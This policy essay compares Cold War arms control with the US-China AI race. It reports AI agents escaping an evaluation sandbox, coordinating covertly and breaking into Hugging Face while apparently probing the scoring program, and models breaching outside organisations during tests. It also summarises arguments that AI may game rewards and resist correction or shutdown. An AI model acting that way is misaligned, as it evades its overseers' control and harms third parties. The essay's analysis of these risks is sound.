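Fear helps to explain why diplomats, who had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, finished one less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Parents were also frightened by a harm that was already happening, the radioactive fallout that tests left in milk and children's teeth. But the crisis also strengthened Soviet leaders' wish to catch up, because they had backed down partly for having fewer missiles.

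Parity mattered most for limits on missiles. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, with verification. The Soviet Union was far behind and refused. It accepted limits in 1972, when it had caught up. More modest agreements did not have to wait for parity. The two countries signed the test ban in 1963, when the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

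The superpowers largely limited what they could verify. They counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, but not the warheads on each missile, because satellites could not see inside. Each side then focused on whatever the agreement did not limit. Even when a limit was easy to verify, leaders could still reject it, as Truman did with Fermi and Rabi's proposal.

### A ban without inspectors

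Governments agreed to ban biological weapons without any means of checking compliance. President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His advisers thought they were slow, unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union co-sponsored, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

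The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At about the time it signed, the Soviet government set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the outbreak. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

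The people doing the work understood the danger, since smallpox could easily have spread back to the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly doing the same work. In December 1991 he toured American sites during an exchange of visits and found no weapons programme. Soon afterwards he left his job and moved to the United States. Such visits twenty years earlier might have removed one excuse for the Soviet programme, though the leadership had others.

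Still, the ban did some good. The United States gave up its biological weapons and lost nothing that mattered to its defence, because the Soviet Union never gained a usable advantage from its own. A state can accept an unverified promise if being cheated would do it little harm. That condition is hard to meet with a technology that might let its first owner disarm everyone else. The ban would also be difficult to verify, because a factory that makes vaccines can make weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose legitimate secrets.

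### AI agents in other people's systems

Advanced AI is the current test of whether a technology's danger can restrain the race to develop it. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

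Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Such break-ins are far from catastrophic, but the companies had meant to keep the agents contained and had failed. This makes it harder to believe that whoever first builds a much stronger system will be able to control it.

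The danger did lead to some restraint. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes its three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Each company could accept evaluators without falling far behind, but coordinating the pace was harder to promise alone, for much the same reason that Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on who should disarm first.

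President Trump took the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At the end of September he and the leading companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he called morally binding. The companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, and an independent board to judge their compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In October Trump announced a task force meant to keep the United States in the lead. Audits may make the companies more careful, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

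### A threat to winner and loser alike

Rendall and his co-authors argue that an AI race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and humanity losing control of the AI. Losing the race would hurt only the loser, so fear of it gives each side a reason to go faster. War and loss of control would hurt both sides, so fear of them might persuade rivals to hold back.

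Some expect a race to make war more likely because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead. They also expect a race to push armed forces to automate their decisions, perhaps including decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if the leadership had been killed, is a precedent.

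Their argument about control begins with how AI is trained. Engineers reward a system for results that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find ways to get the reward without doing what the engineers wanted. Engineers can see what the system does but know much less about why, so it may behave quite differently outside its training. Whatever its goals, it could probably achieve more of them if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It could therefore resist correction without being hostile towards people. By the time it was clearly more capable than its designers, they might have no way to stop it.

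It is uncertain how dangerous AI will become. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but nobody has a good record of forecasting such developments. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

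Fearon is more sceptical. He asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of, and thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from such a system. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore the danger altogether, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to give up to avoid the danger.

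Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to fear losing control of it. If they come to believe in its power, they will have more reason both to fear it and to want it first. Believing in nuclear weapons had both effects on Truman.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted in 2024 that superintelligence would be dangerous and concluded that the United States should race. He argued that a country well ahead of its rival could use some of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country level with its rival could not. The leading country, he thought, could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has also written in favour of speeding up American innovation and slowing the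 country's rivals.

The models of technology races give Aschenbrenner some support. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when everyone's capability is known, a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. But the leader has to get far ahead first, and trying to do so may make its rival hurry.

Rendall and colleagues find several other gaps in the plan. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that China might attack before the United States finished, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The Americans would also have to frighten China into accepting their rules, or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They would then have to care enough about safety to use their lead for safety work, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

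The early nuclear era is a rough test of the plan. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it used that position to propose an international regime on its own terms. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give the leader much more power than a few bombs did. That may be true, but the prospect of such power would also give the other side a stronger reason to stop the leader before it built superintelligence.

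The case for racing also depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, because they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people linked to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of such a race, and they note that technology companies profit from it. The American government has also been inconsistent, letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

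If they are right, the United States might give up less by slowing down than it thinks. But public behaviour is limited evidence. The Soviet Union sponsored a treaty against biological weapons while setting up a secret programme to make them. Frontier AI development seems harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, at least while it needs huge data centres.

### Safety work that rivals can share

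Rivals who can't agree to slow down may still help each other avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the Americans had a selfish reason to share. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away anything important about the weapons.

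Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so any country that learned how to control one would have reason to share the method. Sharing might have a drawback, though. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in their model that making a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have waited.

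AI safety is also harder to separate from AI power than a lock is from a bomb. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and engineers use the ratings to train it to give better ones. This makes systems both better behaved and more useful. Joint research of this kind could advance AI everywhere, or help the weaker partner catch up. Tests of whether an AI could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon may reveal what a government knows about those weapons. A partner might also hide a backdoor, a secret means of access, in jointly built software.

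After weighing these risks, they suggest that rivals might best cooperate on shared protocols and on ways to verify what AI developers are doing. Verification looks promising because neither side can rely on a measuring device that only the other understands, so both gain from developing it in the open. The superpowers had some success with this in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their Joint Verification Experiment helped the two governments settle how to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had signed in 1974 and which took effect in 1990.

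American and Chinese scientists already work together a good deal. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. Their governments have done much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

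### Washington and Beijing talk about AI

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as their first AI dialogue under the trade-talks arrangement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House used the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI".

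The channel resembles the hotline, with the advantage that the two countries agreed on it before a disaster forced them to. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A company or government may also hesitate to report an accident that reveals how advanced its systems are.

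The race continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, but added that people had to watch it and be careful.

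Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the meeting includes it. Neither government has explained which decisions it covers or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a promise is even harder to check than a ban on germ weapons, because an inspector could not easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Bessent also argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

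The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, still under the arrangements for trade talks. Those arrangements give the dialogue regular meetings and senior leaders, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it, as the dispute over Taiwan interrupted the climate talks in 2022. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants them to go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

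Testing rules would fit what Bucknall and colleagues consider safe to share, and if both countries adopted them, neither would fall far behind by taking the time to test. They would work best for products that companies sell to the public. They might not prevent harm during the tests themselves, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they might not cover a military laboratory's system if it is never released.
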